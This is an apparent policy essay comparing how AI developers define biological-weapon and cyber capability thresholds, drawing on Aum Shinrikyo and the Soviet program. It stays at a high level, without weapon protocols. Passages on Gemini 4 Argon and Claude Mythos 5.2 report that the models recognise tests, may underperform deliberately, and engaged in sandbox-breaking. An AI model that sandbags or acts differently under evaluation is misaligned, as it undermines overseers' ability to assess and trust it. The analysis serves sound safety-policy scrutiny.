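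In November, 18 months after the first activation, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had still not reached CB-2. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but objected that nobody outside the company knew what result would have triggered the threshold. He suspects that a series of modest improvements could cross it without any one of them standing out. Anthropic avoided this problem at the novice threshold by acting before it knew whether a model had crossed it.

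Now that the decision to apply safeguards no longer depends on whether a model would help novices, some of the testing has moved on to harder work. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still includes tests of protocols and laboratory troubleshooting, the help a beginner would need, alongside tests of how well a model predicts protein behavior. According to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's next round added exploratory tests of whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support and whether it can invent methods in computational biology, neither of which would be much use to a novice.

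### Whether novices would fail anyway

Skeptics can object that the threshold guards against people who would fail even with a good model, because they lack the hands-on skill. The best evidence for this is a 2025 laboratory study by the organization Active Site, in which language models did not clearly help novices do practical biology.

Why the models didn't help matters more than the result. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarizes a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. The models often gave incorrect advice, which suggests that missing tacit knowledge was only part of the problem. Better models make fewer such mistakes, so a safety case that relied on the mistakes of 2025 models would be a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

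Anthropic's second reply draws on a 2024 pilot with eight people. Claude gave no measurable advantage, but everyone did surprisingly well at basic laboratory tasks, including those who had only the internet. The company took this as a sign that tacit knowledge may be a smaller obstacle than many suppose. That is a fair reading, but the result also supports the skeptics, because if beginners can manage with the internet alone, a model has less to add. With eight people and simple tasks, the pilot is weak evidence for either view.

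The objection also overlooks that a threshold for novices can be worthwhile even if most of them would fail. There are so many novices that the danger lies in the small minority who could succeed. In Righetti's scenario, about nine in ten STEM graduates still couldn't make the virus with the model's help, yet STEM graduates as a group accounted for most of the added risk. Evidence that a typical beginner fails is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, and a trial with a few dozen people could easily miss a change in the most capable few percent. The skeptics' argument is stronger under OpenAI's wording, because a model has hardly "enabled" novices if nearly all of them still can't finish.

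### Help for skilled people

A second objection is that a novice threshold ignores skilled people, whom OpenAI's Medium level covered until 2025. A model that saved a trained virologist months of work but was no use to an undergraduate would now cross neither of OpenAI's weapons thresholds, unless it helped with a highly dangerous new threat.

One reply is that the safeguards, once active, also apply to skilled users, because a filter responds to what people ask regardless of their training. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that the company, whose first threshold concerns help for novices, had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

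The reply works only for models that have already crossed the novice threshold, and only if safeguards designed around beginners also work against experts. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it aimed its filters at long chains of help that would carry someone through a whole project. A beginner needs such a chain, but a specialist may be stuck on one difficult step, and a single question is easier to pass off as ordinary research. Anthropic seems to have accepted part of this, because it released Opus 5.5 with expanded biological safeguards even though it judged the model below CB-2.

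The gap may be small for now, since the leading general models have all the safeguards that the novice threshold triggers. The gap would matter more for a specialized model that is hard for beginners to use, because its developer could truthfully report that it doesn't help novices and release it with no additional protection.

### The burden on legitimate researchers

The third objection is that filtering out help with known agents will also stop students and scientists, because these agents are the subject of ordinary textbooks, hospital work and vaccine research. A threshold for novel weapons would stop fewer legitimate users, because fewer people have an innocent reason to ask about designing something new.

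Anthropic acknowledged in May 2025 that its filters might sometimes block legitimate questions. In August 2026, Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* reported that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If all the removed blocks were mistakes, then at least 85% of the earlier blocks had fallen on people with harmless requests. If some weren't, Anthropic gave up some protection to reduce false alarms. The report doesn't establish which is true, but either way the first version of the filter was a serious burden on biologists.

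Refusal rates give another sense of the burden. On the test of risk-related knowledge, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%, although they are the same underlying model. The rates differ because OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 only to organizations that can show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, a credible use and control over who has access. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a similar program, Rosalind Biodefense, which the company announced in May 2026 for trusted developers working on pandemic preparedness.

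Trusted access works well for a university hospital or a drug company, which can prove its identity, but it helps a student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a poor country much less. These are the legitimate users who most resemble the novice in the threshold, and they have the fewest credentials. A developer can block fewer of them by making its filters more precise, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable 5, but it can't avoid blocking some as long as beginners with good and bad intentions ask many of the same questions.

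The second and third objections also conflict with each other. Restoring a level for experts with known agents would cover more dangerous users, but it would also require safeguards on weaker models, and most of the people who noticed them would be working scientists. A company that takes both objections seriously could keep help for novices as the trigger for restrictions on everyone, and respond to help for experts by monitoring more closely without blocking more requests.

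## Placing moderately resourced groups between novices and states

The novice thresholds describe people who work alone or nearly alone, with little money. A terrorist group or cult with a few million dollars can buy equipment and divide the work, so no member has to master every stage. It may also have recruited a few people with relevant degrees. Forecasters expected most lone beginners to give up within a year, but an organization can carry on by replacing the people who leave.

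Such a group still lacks most of what a state has. A government can train specialists for decades and run permanent laboratories under its own laws. A private group has to hide from the police, which limits whom it can recruit and what it can buy. Secrecy harms state programs too. An Arms Control Association review of Ouagrham-Gormley's book describes how she contrasts the American biological weapons program before 1969, which let scientists share knowledge, with the Soviet program after 1972, which kept knowledge in compartments and produced little creative work. But a criminal group has much less choice than a government about how much secrecy to impose on its scientists.

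Groups may also want things that states seldom want. Fear of retaliation and of harming their own people restrains governments, but a group that expects the world to end may not care about either. Few such groups also have money and trained members, so one that did, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, has greatly influenced how analysts think about them.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that its leader, Shoko Asahara, founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, as well as two dozen properties and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. A 1999 estimate put its net worth at about $1.5 billion. At first, Asahara predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on Japan's parliamentary elections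 and won almost no votes. This defeat seems to have persuaded him to bring the apocalypse about.

Much of what outsiders know about the biological program comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them in prison. Apparently nobody had questioned them in detail about the biological work before. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, explains that the Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical program because it had hurt people.

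About a dozen members of the inner circle ran the weapons programs and carried out the attacks themselves. Ordinary members staffed the production facilities, probably often without knowing what they were for. The head of the biological program had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and went on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

The biological program failed. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult produced large quantities of material and released it several times in and around Tokyo, but no one is known to have fallen ill. Several members breathed in the material by accident and reported no ill effects. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful form of either agent it worked on.

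The chemical program killed people on several occasions. In March 1995 members released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring 6,252, according to a newspaper column quoted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011). Other injury counts are lower, including the 5,500 in research Righetti cites. At the launch of the study, Danzig said the chemical work had gone better than the biological work because a trained chemist can "follow the recipe", whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (*Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, CNAS, 2011).

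### Would better advice have helped?

Bleek attributes the biological failure about equally to the cult's bungling and to the difficulty of the task. If bungling mattered most, a model might have helped a great deal. The program's head had trained as a virologist and lacked practical experience with bacteria. The cult also began mass production without evidence that its material was harmful, a decision that a knowledgeable adviser might have questioned.

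Secrecy made the cult's lack of skill worse. Keeping the key work among the leaders protected the program but, as Danzig and colleagues observed, also cut the cult off from people with useful skills. A chatbot would have eased this problem, because the leaders could have asked it questions without telling anyone else about the program. This advantage matters more to a group than to a lone novice, who has no colleagues to hide from, or to a state, which can hire specialists under its own secrecy rules. It is largest for models that people can download and run themselves, since a developer that monitors accounts may notice the questions.

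Advice would not have fixed Aum Shinrikyo's management, and its leaders might have ignored a good adviser. Danzig and colleagues found that the cult's hierarchy made it easy to start and fund weapons programs but gave power to people who were badly placed to judge them. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, seems to have decided on a whim when to restart the biological work. Members also visited Nikola Tesla's archive to read about earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium. A senior member reportedly went to Russia with a $15 million budget to buy a nuclear bomb and came back without one.

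Fear of the police also held the cult back. When officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not resume the biological work in earnest until 1992. Danzig and colleagues concluded that even lax or merely expected enforcement greatly disrupted the weapons programs.

In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) stresses that the cult failed despite its money, committed staff and motivation, and takes this as evidence of how hard mass-casualty bioterrorism is. Bleek agrees that such bioterrorism is harder than people often suppose. He calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that if the cult had overcome one obstacle, others would probably have stopped it.

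How much a model could add depends on how many obstacles a group faces and how many of them the model helps with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group must overcome four obstacles and has an independent 20% chance of overcoming each. Its overall chance is 0.16%. A model that raises two of those chances to 80% makes the group 16 times as likely to succeed, but the group still fails more than 97% of the time. A model that raises all four to 80% raises the overall chance to 41%. Aum's record is therefore most reassuring about models that help with only some of the obstacles.

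The Aum Shinrikyo case is less reassuring about groups that keep trying. The cult continued despite repeated accidents and failures, and Danzig and colleagues warn that failed attempts may be a sign of later success. The police also had an early sign in 1993, when neighbors complained about a foul-smelling release. Officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

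The cult's skill gaps are well documented, so I expect a good model would have helped it somewhat, but given its management failures, I doubt the help would have been enough. Bleek warns that other groups may be better run, but a better-run group also needs less help. The experts in Rose and colleagues' survey gave somewhat capable groups nearly even odds of success without new AI, and one failure is compatible with that estimate.

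### Google's threshold for low to medium resourced actors

Aum also shows that "moderately resourced" is hard to define. Its wealth far exceeded the $10 million limit of the group column in the earlier table, and it had enough members for a small institution, but its biological work depended on a few unevenly trained people. Whether it counts as moderately resourced depends on whether an assessor looks at what an organization owns or what it can put into a project.

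Google's threshold for CBRN weapons defines the actor by resources. Under version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, a model reaches CBRN uplift level 1 if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and this adds expected harm "at severe scale". The reference scenarios are paths to harm that Google's staff selected using published literature, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgment. The threshold gives no figures for money, team size or training.

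Version 3.1 also introduced a lower level for the same actors and scenarios, called a Tracked Capability Level.

| | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Low to medium resourced | Low to medium resourced |
| Harm | Material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm" | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Before general release | Safeguards and an accepted assessment of the remaining risk | The same, plus a safety case |
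| Recommended security for the weights | No specific level | Security level 2+ |

The tracked level makes Google deal with lesser attacks before a model can contribute to a catastrophe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI, praises it for this and suggests that other companies consider something similar. But it criticizes Google for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm. The two levels name the same actors, so they differ only in the harm. The Tokyo attack could plausibly count as either kind of harm, depending on how much weight an assessor gives to 13 deaths and to thousands of injuries.

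### From Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to Gemini 4 Argon

Google also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Its reports on three models came to different conclusions about CBRN uplift level 1.

| Model | Google's finding |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (2025) | Reached the alert threshold. Google could not at first rule out the critical level, but later concluded that the model had not reached it. |
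| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Reached neither the alert threshold nor the critical level. |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Google cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the critical level for biological information. |

The alert that Deep Think triggered did not apply to its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, but this doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro was less capable. It did significantly better than Deep Think on a set of questions about laboratory biology, and about as well on virology troubleshooting. Google DeepMind had changed the test in the meantime. Since September 2025 it has tried to assess the additional harm a model would cause in the world, whereas before it looked mainly at capability in isolation. The new test is closer to what matters. Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

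Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro against the threshold with open-ended questions about different kinds of actors, resources, equipment and intended harm. The answers were generally accurate but lacked the detail that low to medium resourced actors would need. Outside testers rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second of four grades, but judged its answers too incomplete to give significant uplift.

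The only evidence from physical laboratory work concerned novices. Google DeepMind considered preliminary results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices who had language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. The trial provides useful evidence about the low end of Google's range but little evidence about a team with money, trained members and months to work.

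In July 2026 Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that no model had yet reached a critical level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*. She added that if a model did, Google would not launch it without appropriate safeguards.

The assessment of Gemini 4 Argon came three months later. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's summary, which reports "a significant step up" in capability and new safeguards in response. The finding covers only biological information, not the model's ability to get someone through the laboratory work.

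The word "approaching" makes the finding hard to interpret, because a model that may be approaching a threshold could still be some way below it. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind described a different status for doubtful cases, "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (Critical Capability Level). The blogger Zvi found Google's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing".

Argon may also have behaved differently because it recognized the tests. Zvi reports that it recognizes tests much more than earlier Gemini models did, with mixed evidence on whether this affects the results. The CBRN assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this problem, including deliberate underperformance. If Argon did underperform deliberately, Google's tests would understate how much it could help any kind of actor.

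### What the merged category gains and hides

Because Google's threshold puts low and medium resources together, an assessor doesn't have to decide arbitrarily whether five people with $60,000 are novices or a group. A model that helps people between two classes can still reach the threshold. The graduate student in chemistry, who was hard to place under OpenAI's wording, is covered by Google's as long as she has little money. Since Google's threshold is based on expected harm, it can in principle add the harm from many weak individuals to the harm from a few organized groups.

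The drawback is that a single verdict can hide opposite results for different users. Gemini 3 Pro's outside testers reported that it helped trained people more than beginners. A lone beginner and a cult with a virologist would both count as low to medium resourced, but only the cult would have gained much. Findings under Google's 2024 framework, which had separate levels for amateurs and experts, might at least have shown this difference.

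Resources are also a poor proxy for skill. The scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters had little money of his own, so classifying by wealth alone would put him with an untrained teenager. Aum was probably too rich to count as "medium resourced", even though its biological team had gaps in knowledge that a model might fill. Anthropic's upper threshold partly avoids this problem by describing a team's expertise as well as its money.

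Published criticism has focused more on how Google reaches its decisions than on the merged category. The GovAI commentary objects that Google may involve outside experts "as needed" without specifying when, in what role or with what information. Zvi writes that all the large developers increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgment. In his view this works only if the company has a strong safety culture. Both concerns are more serious when one category covers such different actors, because outsiders who see only the verdict can't tell which actors the assessors had in mind.

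Google could keep the single threshold and publish its findings separately for lone beginners, lone specialists and funded groups. Its open-ended questions already distinguish between actor profiles, so this should require little extra testing, and Google could do it without revealing the scenarios. The results for groups would still rest mostly on expert judgment until someone runs a laboratory trial with teams.

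## Drawing the upper line: state programs, expert teams and scarce specialists

Google's weapons threshold covers only actors with low to medium resources. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a weapons threshold for novices and a higher one for more capable actors and more dangerous weapons. Anthropic described these more capable actors as state programs in March 2025, as teams backed by experts in February 2026, and in May 2026 as well-funded teams that lack a world-leading specialist.

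### Three versions of Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic first called this threshold CBRN-4 and now calls it CB-2. The May 2026 wording was still in force in mid-November.

| | March 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)" | "threat actors", for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "a well-resourced team" |
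| Help | "substantially uplift" their ability to develop weapons | "significantly help" them create or obtain weapons and deploy them | "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological |
| Scale of harm | Not stated | "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" |
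| Baseline | The world of 2023, for the policy as a whole | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

In its March 2025 wording, Anthropic gave three examples of substantial uplift: designing novel weapons, greatly accelerating existing work, and a "dramatic reduction in technical barriers". A model that only made a government's work on known agents much faster could therefore have met the threshold.

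An appendix to the same policy had a narrower working definition, under which the model would have to raise a team with the skills of "entry-level PhD biologists" to roughly the level of "a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team". In the main sentence the state program receives the help, but in the appendix it is the standard for the biologists, who need not work for a government. The definition also covered only biology, although the threshold applied to nuclear and chemical weapons too.

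In February 2026, Anthropic removed the reference to states from its threshold and added a very high level of harm, "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The World Health Organization has estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, so the new wording suggests at least tens of millions of deaths. Righetti's central estimate for a deliberate epidemic was about 2.5 million deaths. A model that helped a team cause an epidemic of that size would have stayed below the February threshold.

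The May revision lowered the threshold for harm, and a footnote now includes events as bad as COVID-19. The revision also raised the threshold for help. The model has to replace the expertise of a leading specialist, and the team has to be able to complete the whole project, from designing an agent to deploying it. In another footnote, Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an example of how many such specialists there are.

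This wording rests on a claim that scarce expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to developing new weapons of this kind. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right that much of the skill belongs to whole teams, neither hiring one brilliant specialist nor using a model in place of one would be enough. Anthropic's threshold would then trigger before a team could succeed, which is the safer mistake. The threshold could also trigger too late, if a model solved enough of a team's ordinary problems that the team could succeed without a world-leading specialist.

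### One imagined model under each version

Suppose ten recent PhDs with $5 million use a model that halves the time their work takes. It summarizes research, plans experiments and catches mistakes, but it can't tell a good new design from a poor one, so the team still has to recruit a leading specialist to finish. If they recruit one, they could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19.

Under the March 2025 wording, the model crosses the threshold if an assessor treats the team as equivalent to a modest state program, because halving the time is a substantial acceleration. The model probably doesn't satisfy the appendix, since a world-class state program would have the specialist's judgment. Under the February 2026 wording, the model significantly helps an expert-backed team, but the harm is too small to cross the threshold. Under the May wording, the harm is large enough, but the team still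 needs the specialist.

Changing one feature of the model at a time shows where the versions disagree.

| Imagined model | March 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up the team; harm on the scale of COVID-19 | Crossed by the main sentence, probably not by the appendix | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Speeds up the team; harm far beyond COVID-19 | Crossed by the main sentence, probably not by the appendix | Crossed | Not crossed |
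| Replaces the specialist; harm on the scale of COVID-19 | Crossed | Not crossed | Crossed |

The May revision therefore made the threshold harder to cross for a model that speeds up work on an extremely deadly weapon, and easier to cross for one that replaces a specialist in work on a somewhat less deadly one. Which effect matters more depends on which kind of model arrives first. So far, models have been better at speeding up skilled work than at supplying a specialist's judgment, so the revision probably delays the point at which a model crosses the threshold.

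### A clarification or a change?

Anthropic explained the revision in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, released two days after the new wording took effect. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic described the change as "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It added that the arguments it had used to show that past models were below the old threshold would also show that a model was below the new one. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic made this judgment alone, and that outside reviewers or regulators may disagree.

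The claim is most convincing if we compare the new wording with the March 2025 appendix. New PhDs who could match a world-class program would, in effect, have replaced its senior specialists. Anthropic is also mostly right about its past arguments, because a model that can't significantly help a team can't replace the team's missing specialist either. The exception would be a model Anthropic had cleared only because the possible harm was not "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

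But the argument covers only models below the old threshold, which are almost certainly below the new one too. A model above the old threshold may also be below the new one, and Anthropic's findings suggest that this could be a real problem. The company reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The February wording of the threshold was "significantly help". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company similarly found in its August risk report that its models may give relevant actors significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold.

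These findings don't prove that any model would have crossed the February threshold, which also required damage far beyond that of COVID-19. But since May, Anthropic has been able to report significant uplift without deciding whether the damage would be that great.

Anthropic has also described the change in other ways. In its changelog, it writes that the May update "revises" the threshold, but calls the previous month's edits "mostly clarificatory". Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold". It seems fair to call the May text a clarification of the 2025 appendix, but it is a real change from the February text, because a model now has to replace an expert rather than only help one.

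The change has probably had little effect on safeguards so far. The news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic introduced protections for both weapons thresholds when it released Mythos 5, even though it had concluded that the model crossed only the lower one. Crossing the upper threshold would also have smaller consequences than Anthropic expected in 2025, when it thought the threshold would require the stricter ASL-4 standard. Anthropic now plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and to share the most worrying pathways with policymakers.

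### What kept the Claude models below the line

Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model, under the February wording. According to *CB Threat Models*, the model could provide specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time, and it combined knowledge from different fields well. Anthropic concluded that the model had probably crossed the novice threshold but not the upper one. Under the March 2025 wording, an assessor might well have counted the time saved as a substantial acceleration.

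Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5 in June, despite finding significant uplift. gentic.news argues that such decisions are biased toward "not crossed" because the available tests can't measure what the threshold describes. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as having crossed the threshold because it was unsure, but its policy no longer requires this. gentic.news suggests adding intermediate warning levels so that incomplete evidence would lead to more caution instead of less.

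The best evidence on the newest models comes from exercises in which trained people used Claude on demanding research tasks. thezvi quotes results comparing Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, with Opus 5.5, released in September.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimated time to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days for Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5 |
| Participants who said the task was impossible in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2 | 27 of 32 |
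| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |

The graders estimated that the time saved had nearly doubled in two months, but no one had yet produced a plan they thought likely to work. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in Mythos 5.2, such as citing papers with only superficial relevance and overstating the novelty of small variations on existing work. The model therefore resembles the hypothetical one that speeds up a team without replacing its specialist. This is good evidence that it is below the May 2026 threshold, which requires the kind of judgment it failed to show.

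But the exercises could understate what a real team could do. The participants had 16 hours, while the team in Anthropic's threshold has millions of dollars and no time limit. A team with a year could discard dozens of poor suggestions and test the rest. Participants also reported problems with the software and tools around the model, which may have lowered their scores and which a determined team could fix.

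Outside reviewers have mostly accepted Anthropic's verdicts and criticized how it reaches them. thezvi accepted the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but doubts that these exercises would show in advance when someone will find a way around the model's weaknesses. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on the earlier Mythos 5.1 and pointed out how much the assessment depends on tests that take many hours of human work. The newest automated test for the upper threshold that MCNAIR knew of was an RNA sequence design task that Anthropic introduced in May. Tests with people measure judgment better, but a company that releases a new model every month or two can run only a few of them on each model.

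There has also been more outside testing than outside review. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. It also reports that the model suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the August risk report but didn't. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would at minimum request one next time.

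### OpenAI's Critical level for biology

OpenAI's upper threshold has two clauses, and a model that meets either one is Critical. The first covers a model that can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". OpenAI's example is one comparable to a new "CDC Class A biological agent", the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's category for the most dangerous agents. The second covers a model that, once connected to tools and equipment, can "complete the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" of a "regulated or novel biological threat" and do so "without human intervention".

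The AI system is the actor in the second clause, so the clause doesn't name a person to be helped. It also covers known agents that governments regulate, while the first clause is limited to new agents.

OpenAI's level is close in scale to Anthropic's current threshold. OpenAI expects that such a threat "could cause millions of deaths" with few defenses available, a toll similar to that of COVID-19. The main difference is the actor. OpenAI names a single expert and specifies no funding, team or training, while Anthropic names a funded team and describes the expert that the team lacks.

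OpenAI doesn't define "expert", so its first clause can be read in two ways. If a recent PhD counts, a model crosses the line when it gives that person the abilities of a senior specialist, which is close to Anthropic's idea of substitution. If only a leading specialist counts, the model has to help that specialist do something they couldn't do alone. The hypothetical model above probably doesn't cross the line on the first reading, because the recent PhDs still need a specialist. It could on the second, if its planning and error-checking let the specialist finish a project they couldn't finish before.

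OpenAI's recent testing doesn't clearly match either reading. Turner cites a pilot exercise from the GPT-6.2 system card, published in November, in which two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get dangerous ideas from a version without safeguards. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. But OpenAI had asked them to use short, open-ended prompts, to imitate an early-stage adversary without specialized knowledge. The result is reassuring about beginners looking for ideas, but it is weaker evidence about experts who could ask precise questions and develop a half-good answer.

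For the second clause, an outside group, Sequitur Research, tested how much of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms the model could carry out alone. OpenAI has not yet set a score for this test that would indicate concerning uplift. Without one, it is unclear which result would trigger the halt in development that the Critical level requires.

### The Soviet program and the case for naming states

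Of these thresholds, only Anthropic's first version named states as the recipients of help. The strongest reason to name them is that a government already has the laboratories, production plants, staff and armed forces that other actors lack, so it can turn modest help into mass harm.

The Soviet Union shows how large such an effort can become. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, and then secretly expanded its program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical and research organization. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, put the whole program's workforce at about 60,000 at its peak. Righetti put its cost at $35 billion.

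The program also killed people by accident. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Fear of retaliation may stop a government from using such weapons, but it doesn't prevent accidents, and a model that helped a state make a more dangerous agent would also make accidents worse.

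Help to a state can also spread to others. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and its partners paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly because they feared that other governments or terrorists would hire them. The funders evidently saw the specialists as the scarce resource, which supports the premise of Anthropic's current threshold. If a model could replace such specialists, paying them to stay in civilian work would offer much less protection.

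The Soviet case is weaker evidence that a model would have added much. Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the program's limited achievements partly to secrecy. A model might have answered questions that secrecy kept scientists from asking each other, but a government that restricted what they could discuss might also have restricted what they could ask the model.

### The case against naming states

The objection that states gain little uplift because they already employ experts applies to the largest programs but much less to poorer governments, which Anthropic's phrase "moderately resourced" was presumably meant to refer to. A poor state program may differ little from a rich private group. By Righetti's figures, for example, Aum Shinrikyo's estimated wealth was about 50 times what South Africa spent on its program. The label "state" is therefore a weaker guide to a team's money than it seems,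 and a threshold that described money and skills directly would cover both kinds of team.

Fear of retaliation and of infecting their own people also makes states less likely to use such weapons. The fear of retaliation is weaker when the attack is secret, because the victim must know who attacked in order to retaliate, and a new disease might look like a natural outbreak. A government that thought it could deny responsibility would still have to worry about infecting its own population.

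Testing is the most serious practical difficulty. A developer can't recruit a foreign weapons program the way it can recruit biology graduates, and what such programs can do is mostly secret. Assessors therefore have to guess how well a program would perform both with and without the model. Anthropic's 2025 appendix partly addressed this by making new PhDs the test subjects, but an assessor still had to judge whether they had matched a world-class state program, about which there is little public evidence. Under the current wording, assessors can compare the model with specialists, some of whom will agree to take part.

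A government may also need any one company's model less. It could train its own, use a rival's, or try to steal the weights, so a filter on a public chatbot would restrict it less than a small team. This is a good reason for a developer to name weaker actors when deciding what its product should refuse. A model's value to states still matters, though, because governments would want to steal a model they would find useful.

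On these arguments, Anthropic was probably right to stop naming states as the recipients of help, since the threshold is now easier to test and still covers a poor state's team that lacks a leading specialist. But the current wording misses a strong state program that already has its specialists and becomes much faster or more productive with a model's help, because the model isn't replacing a missing expert.

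States reappear in Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research, where it recommends that developers show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", would become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The threshold covers AI that can do the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that include weapons development. For now, however, Anthropic tests for it only in AI research, so a model that greatly accelerated a government's weapons work would cross neither threshold unless it also replaced a scarce specialist or transformed AI research.

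## Attacker skill tiers in cyber thresholds

Most current cyber thresholds don't specify an actor, even though developers have much better evidence about actors for cyber than for weapons. Criminals and governments attack computers every day and leave traces that others can study, whereas assessors can't observe a foreign weapons program at work. Developers can also test a model on the same tasks that attackers perform.

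### How cyberattacks differ from biological ones

In Righetti's estimates of biological risk, the number of people who would attempt an attack was one of the least certain terms. In cyber, the number of attempts is large and partly visible, so small uplifts add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises the chance of success by one percentage point. That would add 1,000 successful attacks a year if criminals make 100,000 attempts a year, but only one per century, on average, if terrorists attempt one biological attack a year.

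Most successful cyberattacks do limited harm. NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide from Ukraine in 2017, is often described as the costliest cyberattack so far, and the US government estimated that it caused about $10 billion in damage. That is ten times the $1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophe but far below the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Attackers can also check their work much faster. Someone who runs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a security flaw, usually learns within seconds whether it worked. So a beginner benefits from extra attempts with a model nearly as much as an expert does, whereas a beginner in biology gains little from them because he can't tell which answer is right. An attacker can therefore make up for some lack of skill by paying for more attempts. This works less well against a well-monitored network,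 where each failed attempt may alert the defenders.

In cyber, people can easily copy an expert's work. In 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published an exploit widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, the WannaCry attack, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, used it to infect more than 200,000 computers. Finding the flaw took rare skill, but using the published exploit took much less. A written laboratory procedure is harder to reuse, because each reader still has to carry it out by hand. A model that helps one expert attacker may therefore indirectly help thousands of beginners. Defenders benefit from copying too, since one programmer's fix can protect every computer that installs it.

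### AISI's four tiers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, grades cyber tasks by the skill and experience a person would need to complete them. Most are "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In spring 2026, its suite had 95 of these tasks, divided into four tiers.

| Tier | Experience a person would need | Best results in spring 2026 |
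|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Beginner | About 95% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Apprentice | Less than a year | About 85% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
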